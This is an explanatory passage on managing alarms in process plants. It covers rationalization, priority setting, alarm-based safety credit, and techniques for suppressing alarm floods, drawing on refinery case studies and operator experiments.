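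An alternative that takes less work is to repair only the few alarms that sound most often, which engineers call bad actors. Ten sources may account for most of a console's alarms, so repairing them can lower the alarm rate quickly. For his engineering degree, Snelgar (2015), in *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, analysed six months of data from a coal-fired power station that had never managed its alarms. He investigated nine of the worst sources, including a hopper for material rejected by the coal mills and a weighing device on a conveyor. He estimated that the improvements he identified could reduce the alarm rate by 40 percent, but the station had not yet made them.

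The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that teams forecast the effect of proposed changes by taking the past month or year of alarms from the existing log and working out how it would have looked with those changes in place. The result shows how many fewer alarms operators would have received, but not whether they would have missed something useful.

This approach is weak because the most frequent alarms are seldom the most important. An alarm for an overflowing flare drum might sound once in ten years and never rank among the most frequent, so nobody would check whether it sounds early enough. Scofield and colleagues also object that fixing bad actors only reacts to problems, and say that most companies start doing it before setting any rules or goals.

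The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a full review if the alarm rate is still too high after a site has dealt with its "bad actors", the alarms that go off most often. If the alarm priorities are badly out of proportion, it recommends going straight to a full review, because correcting them one alarm at a time can make matters worse. Milford Haven would have met this second condition, since most of its alarms ranked as high priority.

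A site can also start by examining its most critical alarms in depth. Hunter and colleagues developed a checklist of 35 statements, based on EEMUA's guide, about how an operator notices, diagnoses and responds to an alarm. In early trials each alarm took about 15 minutes, so 100 critical alarms would take about 25 hours. For an overloaded plant with few staff to spare, it seems sensible to fix the bad actors and check the critical alarms in the same few months, then work through the rest.

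### What plants have achieved

Borger's review of the whole refinery took 18 months. On one catalytic cracking unit, it reduced the number of configured alarms from 2,800 to 1,298, or by 54 percent. These totals include alarms that the system only records in a journal, which rose from 165 to 481. The number of alarms that could reach an operator fell from 2,635 to 817, or by 69 percent.

The refinery could not measure its alarm rate before the review, so nobody knows how much the operators' load fell. By 2004, nine of 13 consoles averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes. The median was 0.55 alarms per ten minutes, about a third of the median for the consoles in the ASM Consortium's study. But staff had also been repairing frequent alarms since 2002, and that work accounts for part of the low rate.

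The Kuwaiti refinery has before-and-after figures for one section, run by five operators. Just after the expansion started up, each operator received more than 450 alarms an hour. Al-Mutairi and colleagues report that the number of alarms fell more than thirtyfold after the review, which would leave each operator with about 15 an hour, still slightly above ISA's maximum of 12. Some of the drop may have come from the new units becoming more stable, since the first count followed 15 months of commissioning.

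Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* (2012) describes a review at Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada. The story came from Honeywell, whose products the refinery used. Honeywell (2005) had published it seven years earlier. The refinery removed 35 percent of the configured alarms on two units, and the daily alarm rate fell by 45 percent.

| Plant | Size and duration of the review | Reported result | Source |
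|---|---|---|---|
| Borger refinery, Texas | Whole site in 18 months | 54% fewer configured alarms on one unit | Huot and Moti |
| Solvay, Texas | About 9,000 alarms in six months | 84% lower alarm load | Scofield and colleagues |
| Mina Abdullah refinery, Kuwait | Expansion with 200,000 alarm points | More than thirtyfold fall in alarms in one section | Al-Mutairi and colleagues |
| Irving Oil refinery, Canada | More than 4,000 instrument tags in seven weeks | 35% fewer configured alarms, 45% lower daily rate | Automation World |

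These accounts describe the cost mainly in staff time. Solvay also reports that its insurance premium fell because the insurer gave the plant a rating that only 6 percent of the insurer's customers achieve. The Kuwaiti company considered commercial software and consultants but found it cheaper to write its own tool.

Companies have little reason to publish failed reviews, so the typical result is probably less impressive than the published ones. A large percentage cut can also mislead, because many alarms may remain. Processing Magazine's *Emerson helps Rompetrol cut refinery alarms by more than 95%* reports more than two million alarms a month before the cut. Cutting two million by 95 percent would leave 100,000 a month, or about 3,300 a day. The refinery would have to spread these evenly over 23 consoles to meet the standard average of 144 a day per console.

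A lower count also doesn't prove that the remaining alarms are good. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* proposes judging alarms by how informative they are and whether operators can act on them, and applies these measures to an alkylation unit before and after a rationalization. A thorough review doesn't prevent alarm floods either, as the peak rates in Hewitt and Andow's study showed.

### How reviews go wrong

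A tired team may write "monitor the level" as the operator's response and move on. The alarm then passes the review, but its record doesn't help the operator, who monitors levels all day anyway. The team needs to ask what operators would do differently because of this alarm. If nobody can say, it should probably become an alert or a journal entry. The recorded response is also doubtful if the log shows that the alarm has sounded 50 times and no operator ever changed anything afterwards.

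Teams also keep alarms because they are afraid to remove them. Chemical Processing reports that many believe an existing alarm "was obviously put there for a reason". An engineer who deletes an alarm may be blamed after an accident, but is unlikely to be blamed for keeping one too many. The fear is reasonable when there is no record of why an alarm was added, as the company that had to reinstate its alarms discovered. If the cause, consequence and response are recorded, a later team can check whether the original reason still applies. It also helps if the whole team signs off on a removal, so that no one person has to defend it.

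Some teams remove too much. Borger's team deleted many alarms that only reported equipment status, and later concluded that it should have kept them as silent journal entries. Its first review also covered only common alarm types, such as high and high-high. Each unit kept its own database, and within two years the databases had become difficult to manage.

### Keeping the gains

Alarm settings start to change again as soon as the review ends. Suppose the tank from the earlier example runs fuller than usual for a week, and its alarm keeps sounding at 73 percent. Someone on the night shift raises the setting to 82 percent. The alarm rate falls, but the operator now has six and a half minutes to do a ten-minute job. The next shift doesn't know about the change, and the record still shows 11 minutes.

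The usual remedy is management of change, a procedure that requires people to review, approve and record a change before they make it. Plants use it for equipment as well as alarms. For the tank, the person who wants the higher setting would have to submit a request with a reason. An engineer would repeat the calculation and find that the operator would no longer have enough time. If the site approved a change, perhaps with a lower inlet flow, the engineer would update the control system and the master database together and make sure every shift knew.

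To enforce its procedure, the Borger refinery changed the keys to its control system and gave them only to certain staff, so nobody else could alter an alarm setting. Shift leaders and the production managers above them had to approve each change, and the production managers were responsible for the whole alarm system. Every month, software compared the settings in the control system with the master database and listed the differences, with a target of zero. At Irving Oil, software enforced the approved settings daily.

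The Energy Institute notes that at some sites the procedure for removing even one alarm takes so much work that staff may leave a nuisance alarm in place or find a way round the rules. Huot and Moti concluded from Borger's experience that the process has to be easy and that operators need the alarm database on their own computers.

Comparing settings also misses changes to the plant itself. If engineers install a larger pump and the tank now fills at 3 percent a minute, an alarm at 73 percent gives the operator just over seven minutes. The alarm setting hasn't changed, so the monthly comparison would show no mismatch. The people who approve the pump therefore have to check every alarm whose timing depends on it.

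## Ranking alarms and deciding how far safety may rest on them

After rationalization, every remaining alarm should deserve a response, but an operator who receives several at once still has to choose which to handle first. To help, the review team gives each alarm a priority in advance, which EEMUA's *Alarm Priority* defines as a ranking "by severity and response time".

### Setting a priority

Severity is the harm that an operator can prevent by acting. *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), guidance from Norway's offshore petroleum regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, counts harm to people, equipment, the environment and production. The less time an operator has to prevent the harm, the higher the priority should be. The guidance advises against using more than four priority levels in a plant and against letting operators change priorities.

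Engineers can combine severity and time in a matrix. Each site sets its own categories, and the ones below are only an illustration.

| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 30 minutes to act | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: substandard product, small cost | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: unit shutdown, damaged equipment | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: injury, large release | Medium | High | High |

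An alarm warning that a product's purity will drift below specification in an hour is low priority, because the consequence is minor and there is plenty of time. The tank alarm from the rationalization example is medium priority, because the operator has 11 minutes before a trip shuts down the equipment feeding the tank. An alarm for rising liquid in a flare drum gives the operator 25 minutes before liquid enters the flare pipe, but it is high priority because a severe release could follow.

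If all three sound together, the operator should start with the flare drum even though the tank has less time left. The tank may then trip, but a shutdown is a smaller loss than a release. A skilled operator might save both by closing the tank's inlet first, which is a reason to show the time available as well as the priority. A form that BP has used for alarm reviews has separate fields for the consequence of missing the alarm, the operator's response time and the minimum time to the event.

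The team also has to decide which consequence to rank the alarm by. The tank overflows only if the trip fails as well. Ranking the alarm by the overflow would move it from medium to high. Many other alarms would move up the same way, since most faults can lead to an accident if enough other things fail. The alarm philosophy should therefore specify whether to assume that other protection works.

Ranking an alarm high doesn't give the operator more time to respond. If the operator needs five minutes and has three, a high priority only adds an urgent alarm that the operator can't answer successfully. The Norwegian guidance makes this point about alarms that sound as a shutdown begins, when it is too late to prevent the shutdown.

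### EEMUA's three methods

EEMUA's 2024 guide gives three example methods for setting alarm priorities: a matrix, a ranking based on consequence, and a ranking that takes the maximum consequence. The choice of method affects which alarms get higher priority.

A matrix gives urgent problems higher priority. In the one above, an alarm with a serious consequence is low priority if the operator has an hour to respond and high priority if there are only five minutes. This suits an operator deciding what to do next, but it depends on a good estimate of the time available, and a small change in that time can change an alarm's priority. The tank alarm would become high priority if the level rose slightly faster and left nine minutes instead of 11.

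Ranking alarms by consequence alone keeps a severe hazard at the top of the list however slowly it develops, but the operator can't tell from the priority whether there are two hours left or two minutes. For example, an alarm might warn that a failing nitrogen supply will leave a tank of flammable liquid unprotected in two hours. The matrix gives this alarm medium priority, while ranking by consequence alone gives it high priority.

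The team rates the harm to people, the environment and the business separately, and uses the highest rating. This favours alarms with one very bad consequence, such as a possible death, which an average could hide behind a low repair cost. But every extra category gives an alarm another chance to rank high. If 5 percent of alarms reached the top rating in each of three categories, independently, about 14 percent would reach it in at least one. The increase would usually be smaller because real consequences overlap, but a site that uses the highest rating still needs strict definitions of "severe".

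A site can also combine the approaches, using the highest rating to choose the matrix row and the time available to choose the column. This seems the best default because it accounts for both a single severe consequence and urgency.

### The 80/15/5 split

The usual target is for about 80 percent of alarms to be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, the idea is that alarms should become roughly five times rarer with each step up in priority. The percentages follow this only loosely, since medium alarms are three times as common as high ones.

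Milford Haven's system had 2,040 alarms. The split would make 1,632 of them low priority, 306 medium and 102 high, but the refinery ranked 87 percent, or about 1,775, as high.

Suppose 200 alarms arrive during an upset, with the same mix of priorities as the whole system. With the recommended split, ten are high priority, and an operator can look at those first. If 87 percent are ranked high, 174 are high priority, and the ranking barely helps the operator decide where to start.

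Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged 25 to 30 percent of all alarms at the companies he studied, five to six times the standard figure. The fear of blame that makes teams keep doubtful alarms also encourages them to rank alarms too high, but each additional high-priority alarm makes the others slightly harder to find.

The Energy Institute gives two possible explanations for too many high-priority alarms. The team may have ranked them wrongly, or the plant may have a fundamental safety problem. Changing the rankings fixes only the first problem. If 300 alarms warn of severe harm within minutes, moving 200 of them to medium would meet the target split but make the plant more dangerous. The site should use the target split to check its rankings, and if the rankings are right, it should change the plant so that fewer hazards need an operator to control them.

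Engineers can apply the split to the alarms in the database or to those that sound, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an operator receives 144 alarms a day, of which seven are high priority. If a faulty sensor repeats one high-priority alarm 40 more times, the day's total rises to 184 and the high-priority share to 26 percent, although the priorities in the database are unchanged. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* applies the split to alarms that sound and suggests investigating when more than 15 percent are high priority, more than 25 percent are medium, or fewer than half are low.

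The Norwegian guidance also tells engineers to set a target rate for each priority. The figures below come from applying the split to the standard average alarm rates for one operator. They are not separate limits from EEMUA or ISA.

| Priority | Alarms in a 12-hour shift at the acceptable average | At the maximum manageable average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 58 | About 115 |
| Medium | About 11 | About 22 |
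| High | About 4 | About 7 |

These figures are long-term averages and can hide a bad hour, so under the Norwegian guidance engineers should also check that the priorities still pick out a few important alarms during a disturbance.

### Do priorities help operators?

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy and their partners tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students and professors, and their average age was 25. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, each person worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

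The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23. The first group saw every alarm in white and looked up procedures on paper. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were yellow, orange or red according to priority. The third had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen, and the fourth had these plus an AI system that suggested what to do. Only the comparison between the first two groups isolates the effect of colouring alarms by priority.

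In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed and volunteers had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen valve failed and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, which was much harder, a temperature controller failed, the reactor began to overheat, and an alarm flood followed. Volunteers had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes, the time a worker outside was expected to need to repair the cooling.

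Volunteers with coloured alarms reported more help in telling priorities apart. In the alarm flood, they rated this help 4.14 on average, compared with 2.19 among those with white alarms, on a scale described in the questionnaire as five-point. This difference is expected because the white alarms showed no priorities, and it doesn't establish that anyone performed better.

*Managing the unexpected*, the 2025 study of operator behaviour, examines performance. It reanalyses the same experiment, using records from 87 of the 92 volunteers, so its results are not an independent confirmation.

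Priorities made little difference in the first two scenarios. In the first, people with coloured alarms triggered fewer alarms, but their error rate was no lower. In the second, none of the measures differed significantly. In the flood, people with coloured alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, which counted as an error here, significantly less often, and they kept the temperature under control for longer.

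The size of the benefit is uncertain. The study used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood:

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen, AI support | 31% | 45% |

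By the first model's estimate, priorities more than doubled the chance of success, but by the second's, they raised it by only seven percentage points. The models also differ on which group did best. In groups this small, a change from 22 to 52 percent means about 12 people succeeding instead of about five.

The study compared the white and coloured groups on 31 measures, so one or two would probably differ at the usual threshold by chance. Seven did, five of them in the flood, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But one of those five favoured white alarms. The study reports that people with white alarms were more accurate, meaning that they kept closer to the value in the procedure.

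In both models, the number of alarms and the scenario were the best predictors of error, and the Bayesian network classified about 90 percent of outcomes correctly. This does not establish that alarms caused the errors, because a volunteer who turns the wrong valve sets off more alarms.

In another paper on the experiment, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that some volunteers with white alarms chose an alarm by trial and error, following the wrong procedure, finding that it didn't work and going back for the right one. Amazu and colleagues also report that this group acknowledged more alarms than the others, but the recorded data in *Managing the unexpected* show that it acknowledged fewer than the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures. So the observers' impressions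 are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes people made than of how often they made them.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told volunteers to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but nobody in any group attended to that alarm alone. Neither a red label nor the instruction stopped people from responding to the other alarms.

In the Louisiana experiments, grouping alarms by priority helped students more than working operators, perhaps because experienced operators already know which alarms matter. Priorities may therefore be most useful to inexperienced people under pressure. The Torino researchers say they need to repeat their experiment with real operators and more complex scenarios.

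### Highly managed alarms

A plant's protection against a major accident may depend partly on an operator's response to an alarm. Such an alarm needs more care than others, and the standards call it a highly managed alarm.

IEC 62682 requires sites to sort all their alarms into classes. These are separate from priorities, which help the operator decide what to do first. An alarm's class determines how the site looks after it, including how often to test it, what training operators need and what records to keep. The HSE gives examples of general classes, such as those for equipment reliability and product quality, and of highly managed classes for safety.

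A site can give this care to only a small number of alarms. In addition to the 80/15/5 split, the Energy Institute cites an EEMUA target of about 20 critical alarms in total, or about 1 percent of a system with 2,040 alarms.

For these alarms, the HSE looks at every step from detection to action. A sensor has to detect the problem, the alarm has to reach the operator, the operator has to respond correctly, and a valve or other equipment has to do what the operator wants. If any step fails, the alarm has not protected the plant.

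Suppose the sensor and alarm display together fail 2 percent of the times they are needed, the operator 5 percent, and the valve 3 percent. If these failures are independent, the chain works 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90 percent, of the time. An operator who responds correctly 19 times out of 20 is therefore only just reliable enough to keep the chain from failing more than once in ten demands.

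### What one failure in ten means

A protection's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when needed. By convention, risk calculations use a probability of at least 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and its operator together, so the pair can reduce the calculated frequency of accidents by at most a factor of ten. The HSE calls an alarm in this range a low integrity safety instrumented alarm function.

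Take a control fault that would overfill a tank once every ten years on average and cause an accident each time. With an alarm that earns the full credit, the calculation is:

Accidents per year = faults per year × probability that the alarm and response fail = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is one accident a century. It may sound remote, but a company with 100 such tanks could expect one accident a year.

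A site that claims a greater reduction must treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which means engineering and testing it to a stated reliability. The HSE notes that IEC 61511, the relevant standard, allows an operator to be part of such a system. The lowest grade, safety integrity level 1, covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01. According to the Energy Institute, experts disagree about whether even this grade should include a human response. EEMUA advises never claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for anything that depends on an operator responding to an alarm. At that limit, the 100 tanks would still have an accident every ten years on average.

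This caution is needed because an operator's reliability is harder to measure than a valve's. A technician can test a valve hundreds of times on a bench, but an operator may face a particular emergency once in a career. The HSE warns that methods for estimating human reliability require expertise and that people are prone to make mistakes when using them. Its guidance on these alarms doesn't give a reliability figure for an operator.

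Even a factor of ten can overstate how much operators reduce risk. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* reports that some plants assume an unrealistic failure probability for operators, especially where alarm rates exceed the maximum manageable level. If operators there miss half of the alarms that matter, the tank in the example overflows every 20 years instead of every 100. The error also affects any other protection that engineers designed assuming operators would stop nine faults out of ten.

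### Conditions for claiming the credit

Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* reproduces EEMUA's conditions for claiming fewer than one failure in ten. The alarm system must be independent of the process control system, the operator must be trained in a simple written response, and the alarm must stand out from others and stay visible while it is active. The site must also state and verify the workload it assumes. These conditions formally apply to the stricter claim, but even a tenfold reduction in risk is hard to defend without most of them.

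An alarm must first be independent of the fault that causes the problem, because otherwise the same fault can also disable the alarm, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield. In a calculation that starts with a stuck gauge, an alarm that relies on that gauge should get no credit, so an accident expected every ten years without the alarm is still expected that often.

An operator can also be the shared cause of two failures. If an operator misunderstands the process and opens the wrong valve, the same misunderstanding may lead them to dismiss the alarm that follows. Two alarms that depend on the same operator don't justify multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 to claim a hundredfold reduction in risk, because someone who is away from the console, or has settled on the wrong explanation, is likely to miss both.

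The operator needs enough time to respond even in bad conditions. The tank alarm in the rationalization example left 11 minutes for a ten-minute response. That one-minute margin may be acceptable when the consequence is a shutdown, but it is thin for preventing a major accident, particularly as the fault may set off dozens of other alarms. The site therefore has to check the workload it assumed.

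The written response has to be the same every time, so that an operator under stress doesn't have to choose between several plausible actions. Training gives operators practice with an alarm they may otherwise never hear.

Testing matters because a broken sensor usually gives no sign of it. For rare failures, the average chance of finding a device broken is roughly its failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. If a level switch fails once in 20 years on average and technicians test it every year, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. If they test it every four years, the chance rises to 10 percent. The switch alone then uses up the entire allowance of one failure in ten, before counting failures by the operator or the valve.

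### Why automatic protection comes last

After Milford Haven, the HSE advised against resting a plant's ultimate safety on an operator. The calculation for the 100 tanks supports this advice, since even a well-managed alarm leaves too many accidents. An automatic trip with its own sensor and a failure probability of 0.01 would reduce accidents from one a year to one a century.

A trip also closes the same valve at the same level whether one alarm is active or 300. A flood of alarms can distract an operator, who is most likely to fail when many things are going wrong at once, which is also when the plant most needs protection.

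The Energy Institute, drawing on a diagram in EEMUA's guide, describes a plant's defences as layers. Normal automatic control comes first, then the operator's response to alarms, then trips, then mechanical protection such as relief valves, and finally the design of the plant itself. An alarm is still useful when there is a trip behind it. If a fault occurs once a decade and operators stop nine out of ten, the trip acts once a century, and the plant avoids most of the slow and expensive restarts that follow a shutdown.

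Automatic protection can fail too, as it did at Buncefield because of a missing padlock, so it needs the same independence and testing. The Energy Institute accepts that an operator's response is sometimes preferable when an automatic one would add risks. For example, stopping a flow suddenly might protect one vessel but overpressure another. If a site has no trip for this reason, the operator is the last line of defence, and the alarm should be among the few that the site manages most carefully.

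## Preventing and handling alarm floods

Rationalization alone does not stop alarm floods, because the review team was right to keep many of the alarms that occur in a flood. The team judges alarms one at a time, usually for a plant that is running normally. But when a pump fails, the operator gets separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, and all three are correct. According to Chemical Engineering, the control system's automatic responses to a shutdown can then trigger more alarms elsewhere. Peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems.

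Operators still need these alarms on days when only one of the conditions occurs, so engineers keep them and change how the control system handles them between the sensor and the screen. They usually start by adjusting the settings of single alarms, which takes little effort and is fairly safe, and later write logic that hides whole groups.

### Deadbands and delays

Repeats are the easiest part of a flood to remove, and at Toledo they made up much of it. Octave reports that almost every control system has hundreds of sensors with a deadband of zero, and suggests these starting values:

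| Signal | Deadband | On-delay | Off-delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 10–15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 10–15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | Possibly over 30 seconds | 30–60 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 20–30 seconds | 30–60 seconds |

The delays in the table are for low-priority alarms. Octave advises engineers to assess more important alarms individually and to leave any on-delay at zero until an alarm proves to be a nuisance.

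With an on-delay, the control system sounds an alarm only if the condition lasts for the length of the delay. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* gives the example of a motor, which briefly draws a large current whenever it starts. The on-delay prevents this surge from setting off the alarm, but a high current that persists still does.

With an off-delay, the alarm sounds at once, but the system shows it as cleared only after the condition has stayed clear for the whole delay. If the condition returns sooner, the operator sees one long alarm instead of several short ones.

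Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 90 percent and ripples disturb the reading. At ten-second intervals, the level reads 89.2, 90.5, 89.4, 90.8, 89.1, 90.3, 87.6, 88.9, 90.4, 89.5, 87.4, 88.7, 90.2, 89.0 and 87.2, and then settles at 87. The result depends on the settings:

| Setting | Alarms | When the operator sees the alarm clear |
|---|---|---|
| No deadband or delay | 5 | Within seconds, each time |
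| 2% deadband | 3 | Each time the level drops below 88 |
| 2% deadband and 30-second off-delay | 1 | 30 seconds after the level last drops below 88 |
| 5% deadband | 1 | Not until the level drops below 85 |

The small deadband with an off-delay works best here because the operator hears one alarm immediately and soon sees it clear. The 5 percent deadband also produces a single alarm, but it never clears while the level is steady at 87, so it becomes a standing alarm.

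An on-delay could be dangerous on this signal. In the OPC Foundation's example, the value has to stay above the limit for the whole delay. The level never reads above 90 twice in a row, so with a 30-second on-delay the alarm would never sound, even if the level fluctuated around 90 all night. A system that applies the deadband during the delay would sound the alarm 30 seconds late. Engineers therefore need to know which method their system uses.

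An on-delay shortens the time the operator has to respond, even when the signal is steady. A 30-second delay would use up half of the one-minute margin on the tank alarm in the rationalization example.

Engineers can use the alarm log to choose a delay. Octave describes an alarm for which 93 percent of activations lasted 15 seconds or less, too short for an operator's response to have cleared them. A 30-second on-delay would have removed more than 96 percent of the activations, and a one-minute off-delay about 72 percent. But some activations were valid and lasted several minutes, and the on-delay would have delayed each of those by 30 seconds. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes a more formal method, in which researchers compare combinations of delays, filters and deadbands by how many false alarms each allows and how many real ones it misses.

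### Filtering, single lines and shelving

A signal filter smooths a measurement, for instance by averaging recent readings, before the system compares it with the alarm limit. The smoothed value lags behind the true one. With a common type of filter, the gap between them is the rate of change multiplied by the filter's time constant, which sets how heavily it smooths. If a tank fills by 2 percent a minute and the time constant is half a minute, the smoothed level is 1 percent too low and the alarm sounds 30 seconds late.

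The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate advises against "alarm filtering", by which it means removing an alarm from every display, not filtering a signal. It recommends suppression, which keeps the alarm off the main list but leaves it on more detailed screens. An operator who no longer needs the alarm as a warning may still want to know the state of the equipment.

The system can also show all repeats of an alarm on one line, which EEMUA calls single line annunciation. This keeps one chattering alarm from pushing other alarms off the screen. The line should include a count, because repetition can be a warning, as it was with the low-oil alarms on *Viking Sky*.

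Shelving deals with nuisance alarms that these automatic methods miss. The Norwegian guidance describes it as a "last resort" and calls for a record of who changed an alarm, why and for how long, possibly with a reminder when the time is up. EEMUA's guide also covers one-shot shelving, in which the alarm returns to service once its condition has cleared.

The main risk of shelving is that an alarm stays shelved after it has become relevant again. HSE's *Control systems* calls for controls that return shelved and suppressed alarms to service when they matter. City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), the rules for an Oklahoma water and sewer department, has operators review the list of out-of-service alarms at shift handover.

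Shelving works poorly during a flood because the operator has to pick out and judge alarms one by one under pressure. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that really was filling.

### Hiding the consequences of a trip

First-up logic, also called first-out, shows the alarm that triggered a shutdown and hides the alarms that follow from it. Emerson calls it one of the two most common ways to suppress alarms automatically after a malfunction that engineers have anticipated.

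The logic depends on accurate timing, since a machine can set off many alarms within a second of tripping. The Norwegian guidance calls for time stamps accurate to a tenth of a second or better, although one second is enough for the alarm list. The first alarm can still be misleading, because a slow temperature sensor may detect the original fault only after a fast pressure sensor has detected its effect.

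To suppress alarms by plant state, engineers define states such as running, starting and stopped, and decide which alarms should appear in each. Suppose a gas compressor trips because its lubricating oil pressure is low. Without suppression, the operator receives 12 alarms.

| Alarm after the trip | Number | Shown while stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low lubricating-oil pressure | 1 | Yes | It caused the trip |
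| Compressor tripped | 1 | Yes | The operator must start a spare or cut production |
| High pressure at the inlet | 1 | Yes | Gas is building up and has to go somewhere |
| Low speed, low motor current | 2 | No | Normal for a stopped machine |
| Low outlet flow and temperature, low and low-low outlet pressure | 4 | No | Normal for a stopped machine |
| Recycle valve open | 1 | No | The control system opens it on purpose |
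| Low gas pressure in two units downstream | 2 | No | Expected after the trip |

The logic treats the compressor as stopped only if the motor's circuit breaker is open and the motor draws no current. It then hides nine of the 12 alarms. It can also turn on an alarm that is relevant only after a trip, such as one for an outlet valve that has failed to close. When the compressor restarts, the logic waits perhaps two minutes for pressure to build, then restores all the alarms and shows any that are still active.

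If the breaker and current signals disagree, the logic does not suppress any alarms. This follows the Norwegian rule that an untrustworthy signal must never suppress an alarm.

Milford Haven's refinery adopted suppression of this kind soon after the explosion. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) reports that the refinery installed the software in 1995, before the HSE had published its findings, after learning that a sister refinery was using it. Nuclear power was slower: according to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, engineers had devised many schemes for processing alarms in nuclear plants, but operating US plants had adopted very few. Utilities were reluctant to spend the time and money the work seemed to need.

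### Why suppression needs its own hazard study

Suppose a gas pipe downstream breaks just after the compressor trips. Low pressure in the pipe might be the first sign of the leak, but the suppression logic would hide that alarm as an expected result of the trip. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* makes the general point that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so a suppressed alarm may be one that operators need.

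Suppression can also invalidate a site's risk calculations. These commonly assume that an alarm and its operator fail once in ten demands. Suppose half of the faults that an alarm guards against occur just after a trip, while the logic is hiding it:

Probability of failure = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

A fault that arises every ten years would then cause an accident about every 18 years, instead of every 100. Half may be a pessimistic share, but faults do cluster around trips, when sudden changes in pressure and temperature make leaks more likely, according to Chemical Processing.

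The original hazard study probably assumed that the alarm would always be available, so the logic needs its own study. For each alarm and each state in which the logic hides it, the team should ask what else could cause the alarm, what happens if the state signal is wrong, and what brings the alarm back. The team might keep the compressor's two downstream alarms but lower their limits while it is stopped, so that they sound only if the pressure falls further than the trip alone would cause.

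Sites don't always review suppression so carefully. Under Tulsa's rules, deleting an ordinary alarm needs a full review, but changing its suppression logic needs only the smaller review used for setpoint changes. Yet logic that hides an alarm whenever a pump is off effectively deletes it for that time. Tulsa does require a full review for alarms in its safety class.

Operators also have to know the suppression logic, because an operator who doesn't know that the downstream alarms are hidden may take their absence to mean that the pressure is normal. The Norwegian guidance therefore calls for systematic training in all conditions that activate suppression, and for documentation of the rule that hides each alarm.

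### Load shedding

When the alarm rate passes a limit, automatic load shedding shows only the higher-priority alarms until the flood subsides, regardless of what caused them. This works only if engineers have ranked the alarms well. At Milford Haven, 87 percent of alarms were ranked as high priority. If the 275 alarms before the explosion had the same mix, load shedding would have hidden only about 36 of them.

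A cruder proposal is a "silent control room" button that mutes or reduces all alarms for a limited time. The Norwegian guidance criticizes this because it lets operators abandon an unusable alarm system while the causes of the problem remain. Sites that install the button anyway should keep safety-critical alarms audible. The guidance also recommends a permanent display on which each key alarm has a fixed place, so that a flood can't push it out of sight. One of its examples is the alarm for a high level in the flare drum, which nobody appears to have noticed at Milford Haven.

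### Does suppression improve performance?

The Center for Operator Performance, which paid for the Louisiana experiments, also arranged a test of alarm suppression on an ethylene simulator. The researchers, mostly from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, describe the test in Chemical Processing. The 11 participants worked as operators at a Canadian ethylene plant and had about seven years' experience on average.

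In each scenario, a refrigeration compressor tripped and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and burning off excess gas at the flare. While dealing with the trip, the operator also had to discover that one valve had stayed open although the screen showed it as closed. A scenario produced about 250 alarms with ordinary alarm settings and about five when the alarms depended on the plant's state.

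In half of the scenarios, operators could use "safe park", a program that automatically takes the plant to a safe holding condition. It reduced the operator's work from about 120 control actions to about eight.

Each operator completed all four combinations in random order, with a different faulty valve each time. Afterwards the operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The simulator recorded how much gas went to the flare between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve.

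| Change | Perceived workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| About five alarms instead of 250 | Lower | About the same |
| Safe park instead of manual recovery | Lower | Lower |

Fewer alarms did not reduce flaring, and the article presents no separate results for response time. Its closing summary nonetheless attributes "dramatic improvements" to the advanced alarms and the automation together, and reports that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35 to 70 percent.

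*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version of the study, with a third level of alarm management and six scenarios. Its abstract reports that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. However, the test behind that statement combined workload and performance, so a change in workload alone could have produced the result for alarms. The paper's highlights list only lower workload as a benefit of state-based alarms, but list both lower workload and better performance for automation.

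This is probably because operators without safe park still had to carry out about 120 actions, however few alarms they received. Flaring was counted only until they found the faulty valve, so the flaring figures also suggest that they found it no sooner with five alarms than with 250.

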